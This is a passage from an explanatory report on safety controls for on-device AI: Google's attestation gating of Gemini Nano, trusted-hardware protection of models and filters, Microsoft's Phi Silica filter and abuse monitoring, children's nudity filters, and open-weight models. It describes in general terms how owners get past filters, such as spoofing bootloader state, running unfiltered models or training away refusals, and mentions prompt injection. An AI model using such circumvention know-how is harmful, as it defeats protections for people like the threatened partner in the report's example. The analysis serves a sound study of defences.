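Key attestation lets a remote server check the state in which a phone started, including whether its bootloader is locked. The phone creates a cryptographic key in protected hardware and returns a chain of certificates that describe the key and that state. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* explains that the chain ends in a root certificate, which is signed with Google's attestation root key on phones that ship with this feature and Google Play services. The server checks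 that the chain leads back to Google's root certificate and that none of its certificates has been revoked. Root access alone doesn't reveal the signing keys, so the owner can't simply change "unlocked" to "locked".

Play Integrity is a Google service that turns such evidence into verdicts for app developers. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes verdicts on whether the app is an unmodified copy, whether the user got it from Google Play, and whether the phone is a genuine certified Android device. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains that, on those versions, a rooted phone can still receive the lowest grade of device verdict, "basic", while the highest grade also depends on recent security updates. Based on these verdicts, a bank's server can refuse a login and an AI provider's server can refuse to run a prompt.

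These checks don't show what the user intends to do. Google, describing how phones can sign photographs, says attestation verifies "what is being used" without revealing who is using it. A man who wants to threaten his former partner passes the check if he has never modified his phone.

### A check at the moment of download

Google's server can refuse each request an app sends to a cloud model, but a model running offline sends no requests. With Gemini Nano, Google can refuse only when the phone needs something from it, above all when the phone downloads the model. For apps that switch between Gemini Nano and a larger cloud model, Google recommends attestation to protect the cloud part.

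In August 2024, soon after the Pixel 9 went on sale, buyers who had unlocked their bootloaders found that many of its AI features had stopped working, according to 9to5Google's *Google seems to disable some AI features on Pixel 9* (2024). Android Authority reported that the affected features relied on AICore's models and traced the problem to a failed integrity check on Google's servers. Relocking the bootloader restored the features. Keverenge (2024), citing the Android specialist Mishaal Rahman, reported that AICore's companion app had begun to require key attestation before it would download Gemini Nano.

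Google later put the rule in writing. In October 2025, Android Authority's *Google confirms* (2025) pointed out a sentence in the developer documentation saying that the interface "does not support devices with unlocked bootloaders". The current instructions for free-form prompts still contain that sentence. An app on such a phone gets the same error as one on a new phone whose AICore hasn't finished setting up, so the user may never learn that the unlocked bootloader is the cause.

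Unlocking the bootloader erases the phone's data, so the rule is more effective than a single check might seem. An owner who downloads Gemini Nano and then unlocks the bootloader presumably loses the model and faces the check when downloading it again.

But an owner who gains root through a software bug avoids both obstacles. The phone keeps its data and its bootloader stays locked, so it may still pass attestation. Keverenge also reported that, within weeks of the Pixel 9's release, users had found a way to make an unlocked phone pass as a locked one. Google may have since blocked that method. Even with a perfect check at download, Google could not remove the model from a phone that then stays offline.

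Google has not explained why it doesn't allow Gemini Nano on unlocked phones. Android Authority guesses that manufacturers want to limit what an adversary can learn about their software, which would fit the ban on extracting weights. The rule also stops owners of unlocked phones from removing Gemini Nano's filters, because the model isn't available on those phones. It does less to prevent harmful output, because owners can still run another model without AICore. Even Gemma 4, on which Google builds Nano 4, is free to download, as Chou and Chang (2026) note in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*.

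### Putting the model and its filter in protected hardware

A check at download is based on the assumption that the owner will control everything once the model arrives, but phone hardware could limit that control. If the phone ran both the model and its filter in a trusted execution environment, and stored the weights only in encrypted form outside it, even an owner with root access couldn't get an answer from that model that hadn't passed through the filter.

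Language models have been slow inside TrustZone, the protected area on phones with Arm chips. TrustZone was designed for small jobs such as guarding keys, while a language model needs gigabytes of memory and a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for AI calculations. Wu and colleagues tried simply running Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, inside the protected area with a prompt of 128 tokens. The calculations before the first token of the reply took 30.06 seconds there, where only the main processor was available, compared with 1.94 seconds outside it using the NPU.

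Memory is also a problem, because TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken blocks and a busy phone's free memory is scattered. Wu and colleagues needed 6.44 seconds to assemble an 8-gigabyte block, compared with 0.56 seconds for the same amount of ordinary memory. Keeping the block permanently reserved avoids the wait but leaves less memory for everything else. In their test, this cut the speed of a database running alongside by 43%. They also found that a OnePlus 12 with 16 gigabytes of memory was using 8.83 of them just after starting up. Unless Android frees some of that, the remainder is less than the 7.5 gigabytes that the model's weights require.

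Better designs remove most of this overhead. *TZ-LLM*, which protects weights from the phone's user, loads and decrypts each part of the model while earlier parts are running. A simple version added 11.6 seconds before the first token. With the improvements, the average wait for the first token was 5.2% to 28.3% longer than for an unprotected model, depending on the model and task, and the rest of the reply came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

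*FlexServe* instead lets Android allocate and reclaim the memory but not read it while the model is using it. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath Android, removes the protected pages from the table Android uses to reach memory, so those pages needn't form one block. On average, the first token arrived about ten times sooner than with the simple approach. Other programs ran at 97.2% of their normal speed, and the model generated text about 3% more slowly than an unprotected one.

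Both teams used development boards rather than phones, and many of their figures come from 8-billion-parameter models. Gemini Nano is probably smaller and would need less memory. Given these results, speed is a weak reason to rule out hardware protection, though a manufacturer would still have to build it into a product.

A filter on its own is much easier to protect. Farina, Della Corte and colleagues tested one in *AnBridge* on a Pixel 7 Pro, using a protected virtual machine, a small separate system that a hypervisor shields from Android. Android has supported these since version 13. Their example was a social network that checks comments on the user's phone before publishing them. The adversary may study the filter to learn which words it misses, or alter it to let banned comments through. The filter was a 26-megabyte model, much smaller than a language model. Checking a comment took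 410 milliseconds in the virtual machine and 407 outside it. Loading the model took 765 milliseconds instead of 207, but only the first time the app opened.

Protecting the filter from tampering doesn't force anyone to use it. A social network's server could reject any comment that arrives without a signed approval from the protected filter. *FlexServe* can produce similar proof, a signature that ties a reply to a particular request and model. But when someone uses a model offline to write a threat on their own phone, no server checks for a signature. The model then has to be locked inside the same protected environment as the filter. None of the three projects tested that combination. *TZ-LLM* and *FlexServe* protect language models without adding a safety filter, and *AnBridge* protects a filter for text that people write themselves.

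Even the combined design would leave significant gaps. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if an ordinary app sends the request, someone who controls Android can read or change both the prompt and the reply. That person can also alter the app so that it no longer checks the signature. An owner who wants forbidden text doesn't need to steal the reply, because the phone displays it. The owner can also keep rewording the prompt until the filter misses it. The designs also don't cover physical attacks or side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use that leak from a protected area. Farina and colleagues add that Android can shut down a protected virtual machine at any time, so an app that treats no response from the filter as approval would be easy to defeat.

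The protection also depends on the phone having started with genuine software. An owner who has unlocked the bootloader may be able to load a different hypervisor that provides no protection. In *AnBridge*, the hardware protection therefore still relies on a remote server, which releases the key that decrypts the filter's model only if the phone passes an attestation check.

Google already has some of the parts needed to protect Gemini Nano's filters from the phone's owner. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google lists the hypervisor behind Android's protected virtual machines, along with its private cloud, Private AI Compute, among the technologies that guard the owner's personal data for features such as Magic Cue, which offers suggestions unprompted. Google doesn't describe using the hypervisor to protect the filters from the owner.

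### People who modify their phones for other reasons

Most reasons for unlocking a phone have nothing to do with AI filters. 9to5Google mentions trying new software releases and installing alternative versions of Android. *Keeping track of companies that "care about your data"*, a critical list of such restrictions, criticises the Pixel 9 for losing its AI features as soon as the owner unlocks it, even without root access. Google penalises owners in this way even though, as the list also points out, it is one of the few manufacturers to let them register their own keys for verified boot, so that the phone can check a system they have chosen.

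In its explanation of the Play Integrity verdicts, Google says it "cannot provide any security, privacy, or app compatibility assurances" for an uncertified device. It also can't be sure that a physical phone is making requests for itself and not relaying them for a simulated one. A server can't distinguish a careful hobbyist's phone from one on which a thief has installed spyware, since both report an unlocked bootloader.

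That is a good argument where a mistake would hurt someone else or cost the provider money, as with a bank transfer or a cloud model that criminals might resell. It is weaker for a model that summarises the owner's notes offline. The risk falls mostly on the owner, who accepted it by unlocking the phone, and anyone who wants harmful text can use a different model. Play Integrity's grades let a bank show a balance on a rooted phone while refusing transfers, whereas AICore offers nothing on an unlocked phone. Google could similarly allow the set tasks, with their fixed adapters and built-in prompts, and withhold free prompts. But an owner with root access might be able to use the set tasks to run free prompts, and Google would still have put its weights on a phone whose owner can copy them.

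## Phi Silica on Windows and its adjustable filter

Phi Silica, the language model built into Windows, runs on machines that Microsoft controls less than Apple controls an iPhone, because the owner of a home PC is normally its administrator from the first day. For the same reason, Microsoft could hardly copy Google's rule of keeping Gemini Nano off phones whose owners have unlocked them. Microsoft also gives app developers more control over the safety filter, which they can make stricter or looser within limits.

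### From Phi Silica to Aion Instruct

Microsoft introduced Phi Silica in 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with a neural processing unit that can perform at least 40 trillion operations a second. The model summarises and rewrites text, arranges it in tables and answers free-form prompts. Maginative's *Microsoft Unveils Phi Silica* reported that it had 3.3 billion parameters at launch, while Microsoft now lists 3.8 billion.

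TheWinCentral reported that Microsoft extended the Windows AI APIs to ordinary PCs at its Build conference in June 2026. Apps use these interfaces to reach Microsoft's local models. Phi Silica can now run on a graphics card (GPU) on these PCs. Microsoft writes in its transparency note for the model that the weights and the filter's behavior are the same on ordinary PCs as on those that already ran it. The GPU version is slower and shares the card with games and video editing.

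Microsoft is replacing Phi Silica with Aion Instruct, under a plan that Al-Joundi (2026) set out in *Microsoft Aion Instruct* on 13 November. The new model has only 2.3 billion parameters but accepts about 32,000 tokens of input, compared with 3,500 for Phi Silica. Microsoft planned to give it to volunteer testers from late November and to other Copilot+ PCs in late January 2027, though Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, gives December as the start for testers. As of early December 2026, Phi Silica is still the standard model, and Microsoft has kept updating it this year (Microsoft, *KB5124880*).

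Most apps will move to Aion Instruct without code changes, so much of what follows about Phi Silica should still apply. But the filter may change. Microsoft plans to pair the Windows version of Aion with a content-moderation model, according to Local Model Watch's *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (2026), a Japanese account of Microsoft's description of the model.

### What a developer can adjust

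The current filter looks for four kinds of harmful content: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. One text can belong to several categories. For each category, a developer can set the highest severity the app will accept in a user's prompt and, separately, in the model's reply.

The setting names are easy to misread because they describe how much severity the filter allows, not how strict it is. According to Microsoft's documentation, "low" returns only content with a severity of 0 or 1, and "medium", the default, returns content with a severity of 0 to 3.

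Suppose a user asks a writing app for a scene in which two neighbours quarrel. What happens to the reply depends on the score that the filter gives it for violence:

| Violence score of the reply | App set to "low" | App set to "medium" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Returned | Returned |
| 2 or 3 | Blocked | Returned |
| 4 or more | Blocked | Blocked |

The scene also has to pass in the other three categories. If one neighbour shouts a slur, the filter might score the same text 3 for violence and 2 for hate. If the app allows medium violence but only low hate, the filter would presumably block the whole reply.

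Microsoft's documentation seems to contradict itself about a score of 3. It lists 3 among the levels that "medium" returns, but also describes content at "3+" as high-risk and blocked. "3+" probably means above 3, because the rule for "medium" gives an explicit range that includes 3. The design of Azure AI Content Safety, the cloud service on which Microsoft modelled the Windows filter, also supports this reading. That service grades text from 0 to 7 and can merge neighbouring grades into pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on). If "medium" allows 3, the highest score that each Windows setting allows is the end of a pair, whereas blocking 3 would split a pair. A developer who cares about borderline text should still test how the filter handles it.

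The default is also the loosest setting available. Microsoft's sample code includes a "high" setting, but the documentation lists it as unavailable. Microsoft says in a separate description of Phi Silica that Windows withholds high-risk content even when a developer has adjusted the filter. A novelist whose scene scores 4 can't get it from any app that uses the official interface. Apple, by contrast, lets developers turn its guardrails off for plain text.

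Developers probably can't turn content moderation off, though the transparency note is less definite about this than the other two documents, which describe moderation as part of every call. In the note, Microsoft calls moderation "strongly recommended" and tells developers always to enable it for apps with users, which suggests they could turn it off.

The four categories leave out much harmful text. A fraudulent invoice or an email that tricks someone into giving up a password may contain no hate, sex, violence or self-harm. A threat against a former partner belongs under violence, but a message that only mentions when she leaves for work might score 0. Microsoft's guidance on responsible development also mentions a default blocklist on the device, but a list of words would not catch the message about when she leaves for work either.

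### No published error rates

Microsoft says it checks how Phi Silica responds to sensitive subjects and whether the filter settings work as expected, but it has released no evaluation metrics. A developer choosing between "low" and "medium" can't look up how many harmful replies the stricter setting would stop, or how many harmless ones it would block. Microsoft advises developers to test different levels and look for over-blocking themselves.

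Microsoft acknowledges that the model may be susceptible to jailbreaks and prompt injection, and that the filters "mitigate but do not eliminate this risk". This is true of every filter covered so far, but without a measured rate, readers can't tell whether the filter stops nearly all attacks or only half of them.

Microsoft has published more about Aion Instruct, though mostly about its abilities. Local Model Watch reproduces eleven scores, including 83.90 on a test of following instructions and 55.15 on one of general knowledge, but none measures safety. Microsoft acknowledges that the model may be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The safety measures it wants to improve include resistance to XPIA, its abbreviation for attacks in which instructions planted in a document or web page take over the model. This weakness may matter more in Aion than in Phi Silica because an app can give Aion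 about nine times as much text, such as a whole report or a long email thread, which leaves an attacker more room to hide instructions.

### Why streaming costs speed

An app can wait for the model's complete reply or stream it, showing the words as the model produces them. Streaming feels faster to the user, but Microsoft reports that the model then produces somewhat fewer tokens per second, because Windows has to check the text more often.

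The filter can check the reply in large pieces if the app waits to show it, but if the app streams, the filter has to approve each small piece before it appears. A 200-word reply checked 20 words at a time needs ten checks instead of one. The filter may also have to reread earlier pieces, since a sentence that looks harmless alone can complete a threat that began three sentences earlier. Larger pieces would need fewer checks, but the user would wait longer for each.

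Microsoft calls the overhead "modest" but gives no figure. As with Gemini Nano, the user may have read part of a reply before a later part fails its check.

### Which apps can use the model

Microsoft treats Phi Silica as a Limited Access Feature, so a developer needs special authorisation, or a token, before an app can use certain interfaces. Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica* adds that an app must have package identity, a name and publisher that Windows records when someone installs the app as a package, so that it can identify which app is making a request. These requirements let Microsoft know who builds on the model and refuse developers it doesn't want, but they don't provide any information about the person typing.

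Developers can also load their own adapters to tailor Phi Silica to a subject or style. As on Apple's devices, an adapter might weaken the model's trained refusals but should leave the separate filter running. Adapters work through experimental interfaces, which Microsoft does not support in finished products, according to its *API ref for Phi Silica APIs in the Windows App SDK*. Developers will also have to do further work before they can use their Phi Silica adapters with Aion Instruct.

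Users have a simpler option, which is to uninstall the model. Windows now has a settings page that lists AI models with their publisher, version and size, and Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 is finally getting an uninstall button for AI models* found that only Phi Silica had an uninstall button. Uninstalling the model also takes its filter out of use, so the button can't remove one without the other.

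Websites can now also run prompts on a visitor's own computer if they register for a trial, as Faisal reported. They use Aion Instruct, which Microsoft (2026) previewed in its Edge browser in June and made the browser's built-in model in November. Registration gives Microsoft a record of the site, much as a token does for an app. Faisal mentions a content-moderation model only for the coming Windows version, so it is unclear what filter, if any, the browser applies.

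### What an administrator can do instead

Tokens, package identity and severity limits restrict a signed app that uses Microsoft's official interface, but not an administrator who changes the system underneath that interface. Microsoft accepts in its security criteria, described earlier, that administrators can disable security features. Phi Silica's documentation also doesn't describe any attestation like the one Google requires before a phone can download Gemini Nano.

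It's unclear how much work it would take to separate Phi Silica from its filter, but hardly anyone needs to try, because Windows users can easily run another model. Microsoft itself offers Foundry Local, a tool for running open models on a PC, and Windows ML, which lets developers use their own models. Tarnouskaya (2026), in *AI Development on Windows*, promoted improvements to llama.cpp and PyTorch, two widely used open-source tools that can also run models. Microsoft's *Where Should the LLM Sit?* (November 2026), an example on its community site, uses Foundry Local to run Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with more than twice as many parameters as Phi Silica, in a prototype that ranks medical diagnoses.

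Users can also avoid the Windows filter while still using Microsoft's model. On 19 November, Microsoft published Aion Instruct's weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including modification. It said it wanted to be transparent and collect feedback before the model reaches Windows. The planned content-moderation model belongs to the Windows version, so anyone who downloads the weights can run them in another program without it. Local Model Watch estimates that the full version needs about 5 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home PCs have. On the day of the release, it also listed an unofficial conversion, apparently by a group called AtomicChat, that needs less.

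An attacker will therefore gain very little by breaking the Windows filter once Aion replaces Phi Silica. The filter can still block replies people don't want and give developers a tested component they don't have to build, but it can't stop a determined device owner from getting unfiltered text out of the same weights.

### Who watches for abuse

The move to GPUs gave Phi Silica a much larger potential audience. Microsoft acknowledges in its transparency note that more users make harmful use more likely, so it calls content moderation and abuse monitoring "essential". In the same note, it promises that no prompts or outputs go to Microsoft or any third party while the model runs.

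These two positions are hard to reconcile. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft defines abuse monitoring as detecting recurring content or behaviour that suggests someone is breaking its rules. Detecting recurrence requires some record of earlier requests, which Microsoft doesn't receive, so the job falls to the developer of each app.

Developers can do part of the safety work before release. Microsoft asks them to choose suitable severity limits, attack their own app to find its weaknesses, plan for incidents and put a person or team in charge of them. A one-person company may do this work badly, but running the model on a PC doesn't prevent it.

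The duties after release are harder. Microsoft tells developers to track how often the filter blocks something, let users report bad output, and have people review flagged content. It recommends a way to block users who misuse the system and a "kill switch" that can quickly turn the AI features off. But it tells developers not to log prompts and replies without the user's informed consent.

The man in the earlier example, who wants to draft threats against his former partner, might use a writing app whose developer follows all of this advice. The app can report how many requests were blocked without sending their text, so the developer might see that one PC had nine requests blocked for violence in an evening. The user could be rewording a threat or struggling with a fight scene in a novel, and the developer can't tell which because the text stays on the PC. If the tenth attempt gets past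 the filter, the count stops rising. The developer could ask the man for consent to read his prompts, but he has every reason to refuse. He won't report the output either, since he wanted it, and the woman who receives the message doesn't know which app produced it.

Aion Instruct might help her slightly because its text carries an invisible watermark, which Al-Joundi says Microsoft added to meet rules in some regions on identifying AI-generated content. The watermark could show that a machine wrote the message, but not who sent it.

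Blocking the man requires a way to recognise him, such as an account, and an offline writing app may not have accounts. The kill switch works only if the app regularly checks with a server whether its AI features may still run. A developer could make the app stop after a week without a response, but this would limit the offline use that made a local model attractive.

An employer that supplies an app to its own staff is in a better position than a developer who sells to the public. The employer knows who its users are, can explain what it records and ask for their consent, and may manage their PCs so that they don't have administrator rights. A developer who sells to the public can monitor abuse properly only by collecting the text that local processing was supposed to keep private.

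An app could instead count blocked requests on the PC, without sending anything to anyone, and pause its AI features after too many in a short time. This would slow the man down in that app, but he could switch to a different one.

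## Nudity filters on children's phones

A parent usually chooses the settings on a child's phone, within any limits set by the manufacturer or a government, whereas on most home PCs the person typing a request also controls the machine.

### What the phone does with a picture

A nudity filter is a guard model for images. Engineers train a neural network on labelled pictures to score how likely a new picture is to show nudity. If the score passes a threshold, the phone acts. Lowering the threshold catches more nudity but also flags more harmless pictures, such as beach photos. For video, the phone repeats the check on a series of frames. MacRumors' *Apple's Messages Communication Safety Explained* compares Apple's technology to the kind that finds pets and plants in a photo library.

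A filter on the phone can also check pictures in end-to-end encrypted messages, which the messaging company can't read. It can check a picture before the phone encrypts it or after the phone decrypts it.

What a filter does after it detects nudity matters as much as the detection. Blurring helps a child who doesn't want to see the picture. A warning gives the child time to think, but a blackmailer can tell them to tap through it. A block still works against the blackmailer, but a false alarm could stop the child from sending a picture they need to, such as one of a rash that a doctor has asked to see. Alerting a parent helps only if it is safe for that parent to know.

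### Apple's Communication Safety

Apple's filter, Communication Safety, mostly blurs nudity and shows warnings. It is built into the operating system and on by default for under-18s, though a parent can turn it off. It checks pictures and videos in Messages, FaceTime, shared albums and AirDrop, which sends files to nearby devices. It also checks what a child chooses to share in some other companies' apps. It doesn't cover the camera, so a child can take a nude photo, and the filter first checks it when the child tries to send it.

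When a nude picture arrives, the phone blurs it and offers help, such as messaging a trusted adult or blocking the sender. A child of 13 or older can view it after confirming that they want to. A younger child needs a parent to type the Screen Time passcode, if the parent has set one. Apple describes this passcode as a requirement for viewing pictures. For sending them, it describes warnings and a suggestion that the child let a parent look first, which protects the child less against someone demanding pictures.

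Apple doesn't learn when the filter detects nudity, and it doesn't notify parents. MacRumors reported that Apple's original 2021 plan included notifying parents when a child viewed a nude picture despite the warning, but Apple removed that feature. iDrop News' *Apple Unveils New Child Safety Features in iOS 27* found that this year's system still notifies nobody. The passcode requirement partly restores the notice for children under 13, because they have to ask a parent for the passcode to see the picture.

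### The HMD Fuse and HarmBlock

HMD, a company best known for Nokia-branded phones, designed the Fuse for children. The phone's nudity filter, HarmBlock, comes from the British company SafeToNet. According to Notebookcheck, it covers the screen and the camera, whichever app is showing the picture. It should therefore catch pictures from an image generator running on the phone too.

In a demonstration of HarmBlock seen by Stuff, the screen went blank when the camera detected nudity and stayed blank until the user moved the camera. On a web page, an overlay appears and lets the child go back to the previous page. The software checks the display or camera seven times a second. Web browsing is first checked against a list of banned sites, according to HMD's *How does HarmBlock AI detect and block nude imagery*.

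The Fuse also gives a child fewer ways to bypass the filter. The app store, browser and social networks stay off until a parent enables them. The filter applies to the screen itself, so it covers pictures in every app, whereas a child with an iPhone can switch to a messaging app that doesn't check pictures.

Nokiamob's *HMD unveils Fuse* repeated the launch claim that HarmBlock "cannot be bypassed, disabled, or tricked". HMD built the filter into the operating system, so a child without root access probably can't disable it, though someone who replaced the operating system might. A child can bypass it by using another phone. The claim that it can't be tricked is the least plausible of the three, because trained classifiers make mistakes wherever they run.

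Pickr's *HMD's new device is the first phone I've struggled to be impartial with* reported that HarmBlock+, the version on the Fuse, would be free for a year and then require a paid subscription. If the blocking stops when the subscription ends, a parent could also end the protection by cancelling.

### How often the filters are wrong

HMD's *How accurate is HarmBlock AI?* bases its accuracy claim on user testing by SafeToNet, which makes the filter. According to the launch publicity, the filter was trained on more than 22 million harmful images, but an error rate can't be worked out from the size of a training set.

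Journalists have tried the Fuse without measuring how accurate its filter is. TechRadar's *'It could change lives'* reported after a launch event that the blocking "really does work". Stuff saw a demonstration that used only innocuous images. A reviewer for The Independent spent almost three weeks with the phone and asked her children what they thought, but she was also judging the parent app, the camera and the phone's sturdiness. A proper test would need thousands of labelled pictures, both nude and harmless. Outside testers also can't lawfully collect the most important pictures, which are nude images of children.

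HarmBlock runs seven checks a second, or 25,200 an hour, so even a very low error rate could be a nuisance. If the filter wrongly flagged one check in 10,000, it would raise two or three false alarms in each hour of use. These would probably come in clusters, because neighbouring frames look alike, so there would be fewer separate interruptions. SafeToNet told Stuff that it had worked hard to reduce false alarms.

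Apple collects some figures from families who agree to share them. Its *Improve Communication Safety & Privacy* (2025) lists the percentage of pictures and videos that the filter identified as explicit, and how often children tapped the button for help. Apple can tell from these figures whether children use the help, but not how often the filter was right, because it doesn't see the pictures.

### What Britain has asked for

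Apple had begun turning its filter on for more children before the British government made any formal demand. In November 2025 it turned the filter on for existing accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds, according to Thurrott's *iOS 26.4 Introduces Age Verification Requirements for UK Users*. In March 2026 it began asking British adults to confirm their age. Engadget's *Apple introduces age verification for iCloud accounts in the UK* reported that the filter would come on for anyone who hadn't, and that a payment method already on file could be enough proof. A child in Britain can therefore no longer avoid the default filter just by giving a false date of birth when opening an account.

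In December 2025 the UK government published a plan to tackle violence against women and girls that aimed to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images. On 8 June 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave Apple and Google three months to act. In its announcement, *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* (2026), the government called for blocking by default across the whole device, on both new and existing phones and tablets, and said the companies must do this without collecting any data. It threatened a law with fines and said it was exploring criminal liability for executives as a last resort.

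When the deadline passed, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that both companies had made "significant commitments" but that these did not "meet the scale of this crisis". According to the official record, Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), she promised a law "as soon as we can" and a separate requirement for apps that children use. The next day her department set out three principles in *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026). Phones must block nude images in every feature, including the camera and other companies' apps. The filter must be on by default. Only adults who have proved their age may take, view or send such images.

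Adults would therefore have to prove their age to switch the filter off, whether or not they have children. Parents would also no longer be able to let a 17-year-old see nudity, because the principles contain no exception for parental consent.

The government does not appear to have introduced a bill by early December 2026. It has said it will reconsider whether a law is necessary if the companies do the work themselves. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* that in September neither company blocked nude images across the whole device. Nandy credited Apple with features "preventing a child from receiving or sharing nude imagery" on its messaging and video-calling services, but according to Apple's own description in early December, teenagers could still continue past the warnings.

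### Who is trying to get past the filter

For a child without administrator rights, removing the filter is usually the hardest way to bypass it. It is easier to use an app without a filter, if the phone allows other apps, or to learn the parent's passcode, which in effect gives the child the parent's rights over the setting. An adult who is manipulating the child can suggest either method remotely. With Apple's warnings, the adult may only have to persuade a teenager to tap "continue".

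These protections work less well if the parent is the abuser. A parent who controls Communication Safety can turn it off or type the passcode, and the prompt for children under 13 to talk to a parent directs them to the abuser. An automatic alert could make matters worse by revealing what the child has been looking at or whom they have been writing to. The option to contact a different trusted adult is more useful here, as is a feature Apple added in iOS 27 that lets a child report nudity in a message or video call directly to Apple. The report includes the picture, and Apple may pass it to the police.

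A legal requirement would stop such a parent from changing a setting on the child's phone. But the parent could still use the camera on their own phone, because the June announcement says the changes won't affect devices owned and used by adults who have verified their age.

According to the same announcement, SafeToNet has software that takes a different approach and can stop the camera from taking a picture if it detects a child. Because this kind of filter depends on who is in the picture, it could in principle also run on an abusive parent's phone. It would then have to check every adult's camera and judge age from appearance, which is hard when the subject might be 17 or 19. The government has not asked for such a filter on verified adults' phones.

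A child can bypass any filter that runs on only one device by using another, such as a friend's phone or an old one that no longer receives updates. The June demand covered smartphones and tablets, so it would not apply to a laptop with a webcam.

The ability to get around a filter matters less here than it does with a man drafting threats, who can spend an evening finding another model. A frightened 12-year-old may have only one phone within reach, and a filter that delays them until morning may give them time to tell someone. The delay helps much less if the person asking for pictures lives in the house or has given the child a phone.

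### The arguments over a mandatory filter

Child-safety groups want to prevent nude pictures of children from being taken, because deleting the original doesn't help once a blackmailer has a copy. The British government says that 91% of the reports of online child sexual abuse recorded in 2024 contained material that children had produced themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, says that much of it results from grooming, coercion or manipulation. Its service for children who want images taken down received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. *MPs demand action from Big Tech* (2026), by the children's charity NSPCC, estimated that police would have recorded 11,400 offences involving child abuse images since the June deadline was set. It publicised an open letter in which 106 MPs urged Apple and Google to act before any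 law required it.

These figures are good evidence of a serious problem, but they don't show how many of the offences a filter would prevent. Some victims would use another device, and some abusers would take the picture themselves. The filter's supporters can reply that it doesn't have to stop every case to be worthwhile. The main groups supporting it don't present it as a complete answer. The Internet Watch Foundation wants it alongside protections on the platforms, and the Children's Commissioner for England says there are "no silver bullets". Their case for blocking the camera is stronger than their case for another warning, because a block doesn't depend on the child resisting pressure.

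Stanciuc reported that privacy experts object to the plan because it means scanning people's pictures on their own phones. The usual reply is that the pictures stay on the phone, where a classifier scores them and the phone blanks the screen without anyone else learning of it. Communication Safety already works without telling Apple what it finds, so this kind of filtering doesn't require a company to read anyone's messages.

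Proving age is harder to do privately. Malwarebytes' *Children's phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026) summed up the government's demand as building something that doesn't exist, without collecting any data. Saying it doesn't exist is somewhat overstated, since HarmBlock exists on one phone, though fitting a filter to millions of different phones already in use is a much larger job. Avoiding data collection is difficult because an adult has to show somebody evidence of age. A payment card that Apple already has on file adds little new data, but an adult without one may have to hand over a document or leave the filter on.

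The other worry is that a government could widen a mandatory filter once it was on every phone. It could add categories such as political images, apply the filter to more people, or have the phone report what it finds instead of only hiding it. Adding categories would be technically easy. Apple extended Communication Safety from nudity to gore and violence in iOS 27 with an ordinary software update. Apple has also applied the filter to British adults who haven't proved their age, so a mild expansion to more people has already begun without a law.

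Defenders of the plan can answer that Parliament would have to debate a wider legal duty, and that Apple could already add categories without being required to. But a legal duty would take away a company's freedom to refuse, and it could later be extended by amending a list. As with Apple's trained text classifiers, people outside the company would also struggle to check what the filter looks for.

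Reporting would make the biggest difference, because a filter that wrongly reports a holiday photo could bring the police to a family's home, whereas wrongly hiding the photo is only an annoyance. A law could limit the filter to nudity and forbid automatic reports, which would answer much of this objection while keeping the block on the child's camera. The government's June demand that companies collect no data suggests a filter without reporting, but none of its three principles from September covers reporting.

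## Open-weight models that users run themselves

An adult with a laptop can choose from many AI models, unlike a child who may have access to only one phone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run, copy and change it, and its developer cannot see or stop this.

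### What comes with the download

A model's weights include its trained refusals, but not the filters, logs and account checks that surround a hosted model. Any other protection is up to the person who runs the model.

People who run open-weight models can choose to add a guard model. Meta's Llama Guard checks another model's prompts and replies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, classifies text under a policy that the developer writes. A company that serves an open-weight model to the public has good reason to use a guard, and its customers can't remove it from the company's server. Someone who runs the same model at home can leave the guard out, just as users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its filter.

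The remaining safeguard is trained refusal. Gomes reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has found that people can remove such safeguards from open weights quickly and cheaply. Developers can also weaken refusals by accident. Even harmless extra training can erode them, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of recommendations from the AI safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A hospital that adapts a model to its own paperwork might make it refuse less, and might not notice without retesting the model's safety.

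A developer that publishes a model's weights can't trace misuse to a person, and its fixes reach only the users who choose to install them. Tse and colleagues add that modified models may lose their watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated text. For example, the watermark that Microsoft added to Aion Instruct's text may not survive in altered copies of the model.

### Running a model on a phone or laptop

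The memory a model needs depends mainly on how many weights it has and how precisely the computer stores each one. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding the weights like this, known as quantisation, usually reduces quality somewhat, but it lets laptops and some phones run models that would otherwise be too large for them. Gomes names Ollama and LM Studio as programs that run quantised models on consumer hardware. The Qwen3.5 model family, released in February 2026, came with quantised versions and official instructions for running them.

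Developers can also prepare an open model with Apple's Core AI tools and use it in place of the built-in one, which makes a strict built-in model easy to avoid. A small model can write a short, cruel letter, so a man who wants to threaten his former partner can use an app with a less restrictive model, without needing root access or a way past Apple's guardrails.

The largest open-weight models take far more computing power and expertise to run and retrain than smaller ones, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to be the main source of misuse of frontier models. They also warn that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. As with Apple's decrypted rule files, only one person or group has to do the difficult technical work.

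### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

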